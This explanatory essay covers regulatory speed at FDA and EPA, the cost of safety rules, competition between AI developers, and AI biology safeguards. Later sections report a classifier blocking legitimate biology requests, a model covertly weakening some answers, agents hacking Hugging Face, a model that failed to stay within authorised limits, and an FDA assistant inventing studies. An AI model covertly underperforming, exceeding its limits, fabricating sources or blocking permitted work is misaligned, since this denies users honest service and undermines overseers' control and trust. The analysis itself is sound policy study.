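More money can speed up review. In 1992 Congress let FDA hire reviewers with fees charged to drug companies. The US General Accounting Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. But deadlines may make reviewers less careful. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA disputed their analysis.

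Engler argues that neither money nor missing data is the main cause of delay at EPA. He says the number of decisions changed little after the agency's budget rose in 2023. His own table is less clear, since decisions went from 101 in 2023 to 144 in 2024 before falling to 89. EPA also says its workload grew about fivefold because the amended law requires a decision on every new chemical. Before 2016, it made a formal decision on only about 20% of them and let the rest go to market.

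Engler mainly blames the standard of proof. He describes a biodegradable laundry ingredient that EPA restricted because it might harm fish. EPA's worst-case models showed that exceeding the agency's limit at the known processing site would have taken seven times the ingredient's annual production. EPA replied that someone could still exceed the limit in the future.

This is an example of a government applying a conservative specification. EPA allowed the product, but Engler says customers avoid restricted chemicals because a missing record can cost them nearly $50,000 a day. They may keep buying an older ingredient that is worse for fish. Engler represents companies that want looser rules, so he has reason to pick striking cases, but a safety rule can clearly do harm by keeping a safer product out of use.

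### The two errors

A reviewer can err by approving something harmful or by holding back something useful. Victims of the first error can be identified, but nobody can identify the particular people who died because a good drug arrived two years late. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and President Kennedy gave her a medal.

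Officials respond to this difference. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the agency for approving drugs but had never investigated a failure to approve one.

Regulators are also blamed for delay when the people waiting are organised. In October 1988 about a thousand AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters, and the agency later created faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases. In February 2026 an FDA official refused to accept Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine, but BioSpace reports that the agency quickly reversed the decision after wide criticism.

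Within two days in August 2026, EPA faced complaints that it was too slow to approve chemicals and that it had approved some it should not have. SOCMA (2026), a trade association for chemical makers, released a survey in which 70% of respondents said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays. The association is campaigning to change the law, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that, the day after the survey's release, the legal group Earthjustice announced that two organisations had sued EPA for approving chemicals used to make semiconductors.

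Even in hindsight, it is often hard to tell whether a regulator was too cautious or too lenient. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But the drug damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. The FDA's delay may have led to many deaths, but it also spared some Americans serious injuries.

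### What the 1962 law cost

In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked, not just that they were safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He built a statistical model from the number of new drugs introduced between 1948 and 1962 and used it to predict how many would have appeared without the law. The model predicted about 41 a year, but the actual average from 1963 to 1970 was about 16.

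Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law. He also concluded that ineffective new drugs had been fairly rare before 1962, so the law prevented little waste. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

Critics have good reasons to doubt the size of this loss. The number of new drugs was already falling before 1962. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law, and researchers may have used up the easiest discoveries. Counting drugs also gives a tenth antihistamine the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease.

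Peltzman's measure of waste is weak as well. He judged whether drugs worked partly by how they fared in the market, but doctors often can't tell from their own patients whether a drug works. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third. Many of these were combinations or new versions of old drugs, so the figure doesn't directly refute Peltzman, but it suggests that the law prevented more waste than he thought.

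Comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s, helps separate the law's effect from other causes of the decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas reported in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during that decade and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would have matched Britain's without the law, then the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, which is a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

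### How strict should the test be?

Regulators usually count a drug trial as a success only if a useless drug would do that well by chance at most 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked whether the same threshold suits every disease. They weighed the harm of approving a useless drug, mainly its side effects, against the harm of rejecting a drug that works, which depends on how much suffering and death the disease causes. They then looked for the threshold that would minimise total expected harm.

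For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times as lenient as the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the usual threshold. So the answer to the question in the paper's title depends on the disease.

Suppose 100 drugs reach a final trial, half of them work, and the trial detects 80% of the working ones at the 2.5% threshold. The FDA would approve 40 good drugs and about one useless one. At a 25% threshold, it would approve about 49 good drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones. Accepting 11 more useless drugs to get nine more working ones would probably be worthwhile for pancreatic cancer, but not for mild hay fever. Alternatively, a trial at the looser threshold could detect 80% of working drugs with about 30% as many patients, which would ease the shortage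 of volunteers.

The result depends on what share of the candidates work. If only 10 of the 100 drugs work, loosening the threshold adds about two effective drugs and 20 useless ones. If AI proposes many more candidates but a smaller share of them work, that would be a reason for a stricter test. The analysis also doesn't establish how drug companies would behave if weaker evidence were enough for approval.

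Delay does great harm when the disease is deadly. On 26 August 2026 the FDA approved daraxonrasib for metastatic pancreatic cancer. About 50,000 Americans die of pancreatic cancer each year. If a drug gave each of them six more months, each month of delay would mean about 2,000 fewer years of life in total.

But Isakov and colleagues consider only harm to the patients who take the drug. A lenient threshold is reasonable for an ordinary pill because it can harm only those patients, but anything that spreads can harm other people too. Suppose an engineered virus would save 10,000 lives if it worked as planned and kill a billion people if it didn't. Releasing it would be worth the risk only if the chance of disaster were below about 1 in 100,000, and no trial of a few thousand people could show that. An exception process should therefore be more lenient than the FDA is with some medicines and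 far stricter with self-spreading organisms.

### Faster routes

FDA's newest fast route is the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aims to cut reviews to one or two months for products that serve national health priorities. The first approval, on 9 December 2025, was for Augmentin XR, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA’s expedited drug review activity* (2026). Augmentin XR is a long-established antibiotic that its maker wanted to relaunch, so its approval is weak evidence of how fast FDA can safely judge a new molecule.

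Vouchers have since gone to more novel drugs. Enlicitide, a cholesterol pill, received one on 19 December 2025, and *FDA News Recap* (Brooks, 2026) lists it among the third-quarter approvals. Daraxonrasib received one in October 2025, while its phase 3 trial was still running. The FDA approved it ten months later, but no voucher could have moved the approval ahead of the trial results.

A voucher moves one case ahead of the others without adding reviewers. If a body receives 60 cases a year and can decide only 50, giving 10 of them priority leaves 40 places for the other 50, and the backlog still grows by 10 a year. EPA gives similar priority to chemicals used in data centre projects, for notices submitted since 29 September 2025. Giving priority helps if the cases moved ahead are the most valuable.

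More staff would reduce the backlog. When EPA found 79 requests for low-volume exemptions waiting in 2025, it assigned a dedicated team to them and completed the risk assessments. FDA plans to hire about 2,200 people, and BioSpace reports that it had secured 600 of them by June 2026. EPA funds its reviews partly through fees from companies. Its authority to collect them was due to expire at the end of September, but *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that a stopgap law has extended it.

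The "plausible mechanism" route is for diseases so rare that an ordinary trial is impossible. It follows the case of KJ Muldoon, a baby born in 2024 with a genetic defect that let ammonia build up in his blood. Doctors in Philadelphia and their partners made a gene-editing treatment for his mutation in about six months, and FDA took about a week to let them use it. His condition improved, though one case can't show how often such treatments would work.

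FDA leaders described the route in November 2025, and the agency published draft guidance in February 2026. Developers must identify the exact defect, show that the treatment corrects it, and compare patients' outcomes with the known course of the disease. If several patients in a row are treated successfully, each with a slightly different version of the treatment, FDA could approve the general method. KJ was treated before the route existed, and as of October 2026 it was too early to tell whether the route would produce many approved therapies.

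This approval route would partly suit a constrained AI, which could design a new gene edit for each patient inside a sealed laboratory. An edit to a child's liver cells also shouldn't spread to anyone else. But the route relies on understanding the disease instead of running large trials. That understanding is available when the cause is a single broken gene, but rarely for something like kidney failure.

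Approving a platform goes further, because reviewers examine the shared parts of a family of products once, then check only what differs. Flu vaccine makers, for example, already change the virus strains each year without running a new trial to show that the vaccine prevents illness. EPA takes a similar approach to chemicals with its standard conditions for battery cathodes. If reviewing a platform takes as much work as five ordinary cases and each product on it then takes a tenth of a case, 100 products take the work of 15 cases instead of 100.

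When products share a platform, however, a mistake about the shared part affects all of them. Congress created an FDA status for such platforms in 2022. In June 2025, FDA gave it to a modified virus that Sarepta uses to carry genes into muscle cells. FDA was able to revoke the status the next month, after three patients who had received therapies using that virus died of liver failure. For an AI's products, reviewers should approve a platform only if the parts that change can't alter how the product spreads or how long it lasts.

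### When the reviewer is also an AI

If AI speeds up proposals, it could also speed up review. The FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help staff read and summarise documents. An FDA scientist who had tried an earlier version said that tasks that used to take three days took minutes with it. But in July 2025, CNN reported that staff had caught Elsa making up studies. Checking for such errors uses up some of the time saved.

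EPA's plans were at an earlier stage. Borst's *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* reported in August 2025 that the agency was counting on AI models nobody had yet built. The National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA to Use AI to Expedite Chemical Reviews* describes one of them, an "AI Chemist Assistant" that would find data on similar chemicals and might save hundreds of staff hours per review. EPA still had a backlog of 571 in June 2026.

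Faster reading would remove only part of the delay. Of the 427 notices pending at EPA in April 2025, 189 were in risk assessment, where an AI assistant would help most. Another 102 were awaiting EPA's decision on restrictions, and the rest were waiting for companies. Human checks would also limit the gain. EPA's policy requires people to verify every conclusion an AI reaches, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA eyes artificial intelligence to speed up chemical safety reviews*. If checking takes a fifth as long as a full review, a body that decided 50 cases a year could decide at most 250. With 500 arriving each year, its backlog would still grow by at least 250 a year.

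Removing human review would lift that limit, but the AI reviewer may share the proposing AI's errors. Both probably learned from the same papers and databases. If those sources wrongly list a group of chemicals as harmless, the first AI will propose one and the second will approve it, even if neither is hostile.

There is some evidence that this happens. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used exam questions, not safety reviews, but its results suggest that buying an AI reviewer from another company would not make it independent.

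Testing an AI reviewer on old cases is also difficult because it may already know the outcomes. An AI that rejects thalidomide, for example, may have read that the drug caused birth defects. A fairer test would use substances whose toxicity results are unpublished. Companies and regulators hold plenty of these results, and a sealed laboratory could produce more.

Reviewers can avoid some of the danger by letting the AI send any case to a human but not approve one by itself. The problems it misses then cause no extra approvals, provided the humans don't become careless because they expect it to catch them. But this also saves the least time. Saving more would require letting the AI approve cases alone. People could start with close relatives of well-studied chemicals, where they can check its judgement against real measurements. An AI that invents unfamiliar substances would still have to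 wait for human reviewers and new experiments.

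## Would developers and laboratories abandon constrained systems?

Waiting for reviewers hurts a company much more if its rivals don't have to wait. Suppose two companies use equally capable AI to look for new battery materials. One accepts conservative rules, while the other lets its AI test materials anywhere and sells whatever works. The second company finds more, earns more and has more to spend on its next AI. Carmakers design their batteries around its materials, so later products have to fit its standard. The first company then has to drop the rules or leave the market, and either way the rules no longer restrain anyone.

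Suppose two companies share a market worth £100 million a year, and working without the safety rules costs a company £10 million a year in accidents. If both follow the rules, each earns £50 million. If only one does, its rival takes 80% of the sales and earns £70 million after accident costs, while the rule-follower earns £20 million. If neither does, each earns £40 million. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company earns more by abandoning the rules whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both kept them than if neither did.

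The dilemma disappears if breaking the rules gives a small enough advantage. If it won a company only 55% of the sales, the company would earn £45 million after accidents, less than the £50 million it could earn by keeping the rules. A company whose rival broke the rules would also do better to keep them, earning £45 million instead of £40 million. The worry therefore depends on the size of the safety tax and on who pays for accidents. The £10 million covers only the company's own losses, not harm to everyone else.

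### Tools that turn into agents

Hatfield-Dodds argues against proposals to have AI write formally verified software as a substitute for building generally capable AI. He likes verified software but calls this plan "uncompetitive" because he doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

He also thinks "tool AI", which only answers questions, is unstable. Someone will ask the tool which action is best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. If a short program repeats the question after every action, the tool has become an agent, a system that pursues a goal by acting in the world.

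Omohundro has replied that nobody needs to give up machine learning. In his scheme, a powerful AI accepts only formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs. He thinks it could solve any problem people want solved as well as an AI that pursues its own goals could. He agrees that people can easily turn a tool into an agent, so he wants gatekeepers between AI and the machines it could control. He says this would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments could regulate, but he worries that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to do harm.

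Omohundro's claim seems right for problems that people can state formally, such as finding a molecule that fits a known protein, but wrong for finding out why a kidney disease gets worse. Hatfield-Dodds therefore has good reason to expect that some work will always be left over. But his first claim is weaker against physical rules, which don't limit how the AI thinks or what it may be asked, so a company could run the best machine-learning model on the market inside its sealed laboratory.

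His second claim is a bigger problem for physical rules. If designs may leave the building, anyone can send them to a robot in another building and run the loop there. Omohundro's locked DNA synthesisers would stop this only if every synthesiser had a lock. A laboratory with an unlocked machine would have an advantage over one with only locked machines, and the companies would again face the prisoner's dilemma.

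### Reusable models and checkable promises

Ammann expects the cost of guarantees to fall because people can reuse world models and safety specifications. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with her and her co-author Ben Goldhaber, she contrasts this with ordinary safety testing, which a company has to adapt and repeat for each new AI it trains. A world model of an electricity grid remains useful whichever AI runs the grid.

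If the model and specification cost F to build, and checking each project against them costs v, then n projects cost F/n + v each. With F at £100 million and v at £1 million, ten projects cost £11 million each and a thousand cost £1.1 million each. The cost per project can't fall below £1 million, because every project has to be checked.

This favours rules about buildings. A model of a laboratory's airlocks and drains works for nearly every compound that robots make inside, so F is most of the cost and the laboratory can spread it across many compounds. An exception for a new drug requires new facts about that drug, so v is most of the cost and reuse helps much less. But if everyone can use the finished model, each company would rather wait for a rival to pay F. Public money can help, and the tools ARIA funds are open source or permissively licensed by default.

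Some customers may also pay extra for a guarantee. Ammann says many businesses can't make much use of today's AI because they have to double-check everything it does, or because their clients demand more reliability than it offers. A company running a chemical reactor, for example, could prefer a constrained system.

Her other argument is about trust between rivals. She imagines a company announcing that it has built an extremely powerful AI, has made it safe and will now deploy it. Its rivals can't tell whether either claim is true, or whether the company considered their interests. If the company published its world model, specification and verifier, the rivals could check for themselves. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists facts that rivals might want to check, such as whether a computing cluster has stayed below an agreed limit while training an AI. The company could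 prove such facts without revealing its trade secrets by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

If one of the battery companies secretly drops the rules, it earns an extra £20 million a year until its rival notices and drops them too. After that, each earns £10 million a year less than when both kept the rules. If the rival takes a year to notice, the cheat's losses cancel its gains after another two years. If the rival notices within a month, the losses cancel the gains within another two months. Fast, reliable checks therefore make cheating much less attractive, provided that the rival responds.

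But a proof covers only the laboratory it describes. A company could run a verified laboratory in Manchester and a secret one elsewhere. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then built a very large secret weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Rivals would need a way to find undeclared laboratories as well as check declared ones.

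### What six months costs

If a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, a safety rule that adds six months increases that time by about 4%. A rival whose AI ignores the rule gains little, because its drugs have to go through the same trials. In software, where a company might release a new version every six months, the same delay would double the wait, and the company could lose the market.

Some materials, like software, can reach the market much faster than drugs. US law doesn't require a company to notify EPA about a new mixture of chemicals that are already in use, so a new glue might take 18 months from idea to sale. Six extra months would lengthen that by a third, and customers who had already tested a rival's glue and adjusted their machines to it might never switch.

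The 4% also understates what a delay costs a drug company. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing. If a company files two years into a 12-year project, it has ten years of protected sales, and a six-month delay removes 5% of that time. The company loses the last six months before cheap copies arrive, when sales are often near their peak. For a drug earning £1 billion a year, the loss is about £500 million, although patent extensions can restore some of the time.

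A delay before filing is much more dangerous, because the patent generally goes to whoever files first. The no-novel-release rule avoids this delay. A patent application contains only information, so the company can file as soon as it has results from inside the building and wait afterwards. If the rules also held back designs until a review body approved them, an unconstrained rival with the same idea could file first and get the patent.

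The safety tax could also grow as AI improves. If better trials and faster discovery cut the 12 years to six, the same six-month delay would add 8%. Reviewers would have to get faster at about the same rate as the rest of the process to keep the tax constant.

### Making every competitor pay

Governments can remove most of the advantage of ignoring a rule by controlling who may sell. A foreign drug company can't skip trials and still sell in America, because the FDA requires the same evidence from everyone. In Ammann's example, a car that passes the safety checks may drive on Italian motorways, and its maker is still free to choose the shape and colour.

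Market access can also put pressure on countries that reject a rule. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required its members to stop importing those chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Staying out meant losing customers, and every country eventually joined. (Poorer countries also got extra time and money, so the trade limits don't deserve all the credit.)

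Customs officers could detect a banned refrigerant in a cylinder, but they can't tell from a sample of plastic whether the AI that invented it was following any rules. An importing country would have to ask for evidence of how the laboratory worked, and Ammann's checkable guarantees would help provide it. Restricting market access wouldn't deter a company or an army that wanted the results for its own use.

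Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so it should make unconstrained research more expensive. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing £1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is £1 billion, but a company worth £1 billion has an expected loss of only £1 million, so it would run the experiment for a profit of £2 million.

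Lawmakers could promise companies some protection from lawsuits if they follow the rules. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, suggested this to Ammann and Goldhaber as a possible bargain between developers and the public, and Ammann thought there was at least hope for it. The protection would be worth most to companies that expect ordinary lawsuits, such as drug makers, but it would leave victims worse off if the rules proved too weak.

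Insurers can also enforce safety, because they can charge careless customers more. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. An insurer could do the same for a sealed laboratory, using records of how often filters fail. No such records exist for harms that have never happened, and insurers may refuse to cover those harms. In 1957 the US Congress capped what nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, partly because private insurers would not cover the worst case. The cap helped the industry grow, but the companies did not bear the full risk.

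Law and market access are therefore the stronger tools for preventing catastrophes, while liability and insurance suit smaller harms. All four work best within one country. A national rule protects a careful laboratory from careless competitors at home but not from those abroad, unless the country also controls imports.

### ARIA stops counting on consensus

According to the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis, the Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to address this problem by showing that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

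In November 2025 the programme cancelled the part that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and verification. In 2026 Ammann redirected the programme towards making society more resilient, because consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

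The loss of hope for consensus is evidence about politics. If Ammann is right, a company that adopts a gatekeeper in the next few years will probably have to compete with companies that don't. This is only one person's judgement, and the thesis doesn't argue it in detail, but it deserves some weight because her programme had strong reason to hope for consensus.

It is not evidence that gatekeepers don't work. Better general models should make it easier to write world models and find proofs. They could also lower the safety tax, because a constrained laboratory could use the same frontier model as its rivals.

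The approach has not been tested in chemistry or biology. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections used by power grids and water systems. One reason he gave was that feedback is fast in information technology. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time to extend the work to new molecules.

The new plan does have the advantage of not depending on rivals. Verified software makes a water company harder to attack even if the attacker's AI follows no rules.

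### Biology questions that AI models won't answer

AI companies already restrict what their models will do for biologists. These restrictions are almost the reverse of the physical rules, because they limit information rather than physical actions. They can't show how productive a sealed laboratory would be, but they give some evidence about whether people tolerate a constrained system when they have alternatives.

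OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said that the company's models would err on the side of caution with the general public, explaining the science but withholding detailed laboratory instructions that might help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI also planned to give vetted institutions fuller access.

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that small AI systems called classifiers check each request and send anything that looks like restricted biology to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but says the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months.

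pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and some sessions stopped mid-task.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. The change mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients, students and doctors. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

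The classifier works like a conservative specification. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. With two months' work, Anthropic could shrink this margin for schoolchildren's questions, which look quite different from those of a weapons project. The margin is much harder to shrink for drug developers, because their legitimate work can involve pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

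Companies also have to decide whether to tell users when a restriction applies. Fable 5 showed a notice when it diverted a biology question, but Fortune (2026) reported that it gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI research without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Critics said that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them that it won't. A hidden restriction seems especially likely to drive scientists away, since a laboratory might spend months on a plan that the AI had deliberately weakened.

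### How large is this safety tax?

In September 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. As a rough estimate, the stricter safeguards seem to have reduced the number of successes on this test by about 8%.

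Biologists without vetted access probably lose much more, because the safeguards send their research questions to Claude Opus 5. On a test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. The company reported these figures itself, and test scores are only a rough guide to success in a laboratory.

Scientists who pass vetting regain most of the benefit that constraints remove. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked in tests by outside laboratories, compared with 10 to 15% for typical methods. A company that switched from this model to a typical method would have to make three to five times as many designs to get the same number that work, which is a strong reason to accept some vetting.

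OpenAI also offers vetted access to a specialised model, described in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The model is for organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict access to approved staff. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. The programme accepted only American customers at first and opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

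OpenAI has a separate programme for biologists who want to use its ordinary models. Under the conditions in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must name someone to watch for insider threats and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If they break the terms and someone else sues OpenAI over the harm, they must cover the cost. This gives customers a reason to be careful, but a small biotech company, like the company in the liability example, could not pay for a catastrophe.

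A large drug company has lawyers and security staff who can meet such conditions. A five-person university group may not, and a group outside the United States may not be eligible at all. As of September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. It has also offered academic scientists free and discounted subscriptions, but those in biology and chemistry can use only its Opus models. These smaller groups have the strongest reason to switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run on their own computers and strip of its safeguards.

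Anthropic's figures measure how often the safeguards divert a request, so they can't show whether the restrictions drive biologists away. A useful study would compare biologists' use of open-weight models before and after June 2026, or follow laboratories that were denied vetted access. It would also have to distinguish biologists who left because of the restrictions from those who left for a cheaper model.

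Some drug developers have clearly kept using constrained systems. TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs* describes several projects that Anthropic publicised in October 2026. BigHat Biosciences used Claude with automated equipment to make and test about 1,010 versions of two antibody fragments in ten weeks. The best version of one fragment attached to its cancer target more than ten times as tightly as the original. At Enveda, Claude cut the time people spent checking manufacturing documents by 89%. But Anthropic chose these partners, so their results don't show how many other customers gave up.

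The same month, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 more partners and said the company had supported hundreds of research projects. Anthropic gives many of these scientists free use of Claude, so their choice to use it doesn't show what they would pay for a restricted model. Lowering the price, as Anthropic does here, is one way for a developer to keep users despite a safety tax.

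Anthropic has also started to develop drugs itself. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company, in July and announced the purchase on 27 October. Mithril used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and reached a first positive result in mice for a rare muscular dystrophy in under 18 months. The result is weak because it compares seven treated mice with four untreated ones that the researchers had tested months earlier. Claude also made mistakes, at least three of which reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent.

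Because of the purchase, a biotech company that applies for vetted access to Mythos 5.1 may be applying to a competitor, which will learn something about its plans and can turn it down. An independent body would be a better judge of who qualifies.

Developers also face pressure to be stricter. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) notes that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that companies use to train AI. If governments imposed such controls on every developer, including those that publish open-weight models, users would have fewer unrestricted models to switch to.

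### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise because of competition. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the worry about the two battery companies, and it is now part of a developer's own policy.

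OpenAI's conduct in September is evidence on the other side. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company would give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that later that month the company dropped plans to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

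OpenAI's decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release even in a close race. But OpenAI made them after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, when regulators and customers were watching. Few businesses want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to give up the release. It also already had a strong model on sale. Conservative physical rules would require more, because a company would have to spend years holding back a product that worked well and that customers wanted.

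Four months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic released its flagship model with nearly all biology blocked and put up with the complaints. Developers seem more willing to restrict particular uses of a product than to stop developing it. That is mildly encouraging for a containment rule, which lets research continue.

Developers may also be more willing to accept a limit if a rival accepts it too. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development at the frontier and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Evaluators could tell each company fairly quickly if the other had dropped a limit both had accepted, though they can't prove that a laboratory is safe.
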